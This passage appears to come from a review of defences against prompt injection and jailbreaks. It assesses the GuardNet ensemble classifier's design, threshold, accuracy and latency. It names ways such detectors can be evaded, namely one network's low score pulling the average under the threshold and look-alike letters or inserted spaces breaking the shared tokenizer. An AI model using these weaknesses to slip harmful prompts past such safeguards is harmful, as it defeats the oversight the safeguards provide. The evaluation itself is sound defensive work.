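This supports using different methods together, but the attacker had targeted only one of them. An attacker who knew about all of them might do better. Twenty attacks are also too few for a precise estimate, since a system that misses one attack in eight would still catch all 20 about 7% of the time.

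*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) combines three small BiLSTM networks with about 47 million parameters in total. BiLSTMs are an older design that processes text one token at a time in both directions. One network produces few false alarms, another favours recall, and the third sorts prompts into 15 classes and contributes the probability that a prompt isn't harmless. GuardNet averages the three probabilities and flags a prompt at 0.65 or above. Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 average 0.6, so one network's low score can let an attack through even when the other two scores are above the threshold.

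GuardNet takes about 50 ms on a CPU, which would suit many gateways, but its accuracy is less convincing. It had an F1 of 0.92 on 50 test prompts, though Neves and colleagues acknowledge that information from known attacks had partly leaked into the test. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 on the same prompts was 0.77.

On 200 new prompts, half of them harmful, GuardNet had a ROC-AUC of 0.747. At the threshold with the best F1, it caught 85% of the harmful prompts but flagged 53% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.714. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.667. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, so the result is better evidence about detecting harmful requests than about detecting injection.

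GuardNet's published tests don't include deliberately altered text. Its three networks use the same kind of subword tokenizer, so an unusual letter could break up a word for all of them. A combination of networks should be more robust if they process text in different ways. Neves and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Kushnerov and colleagues in which tiny networks that read single characters seemed to handle look-alike letters and inserted spaces best. These networks had only about 22,000 to 24,000 parameters, so a gateway could run one beside its main classifier with almost no extra computation.
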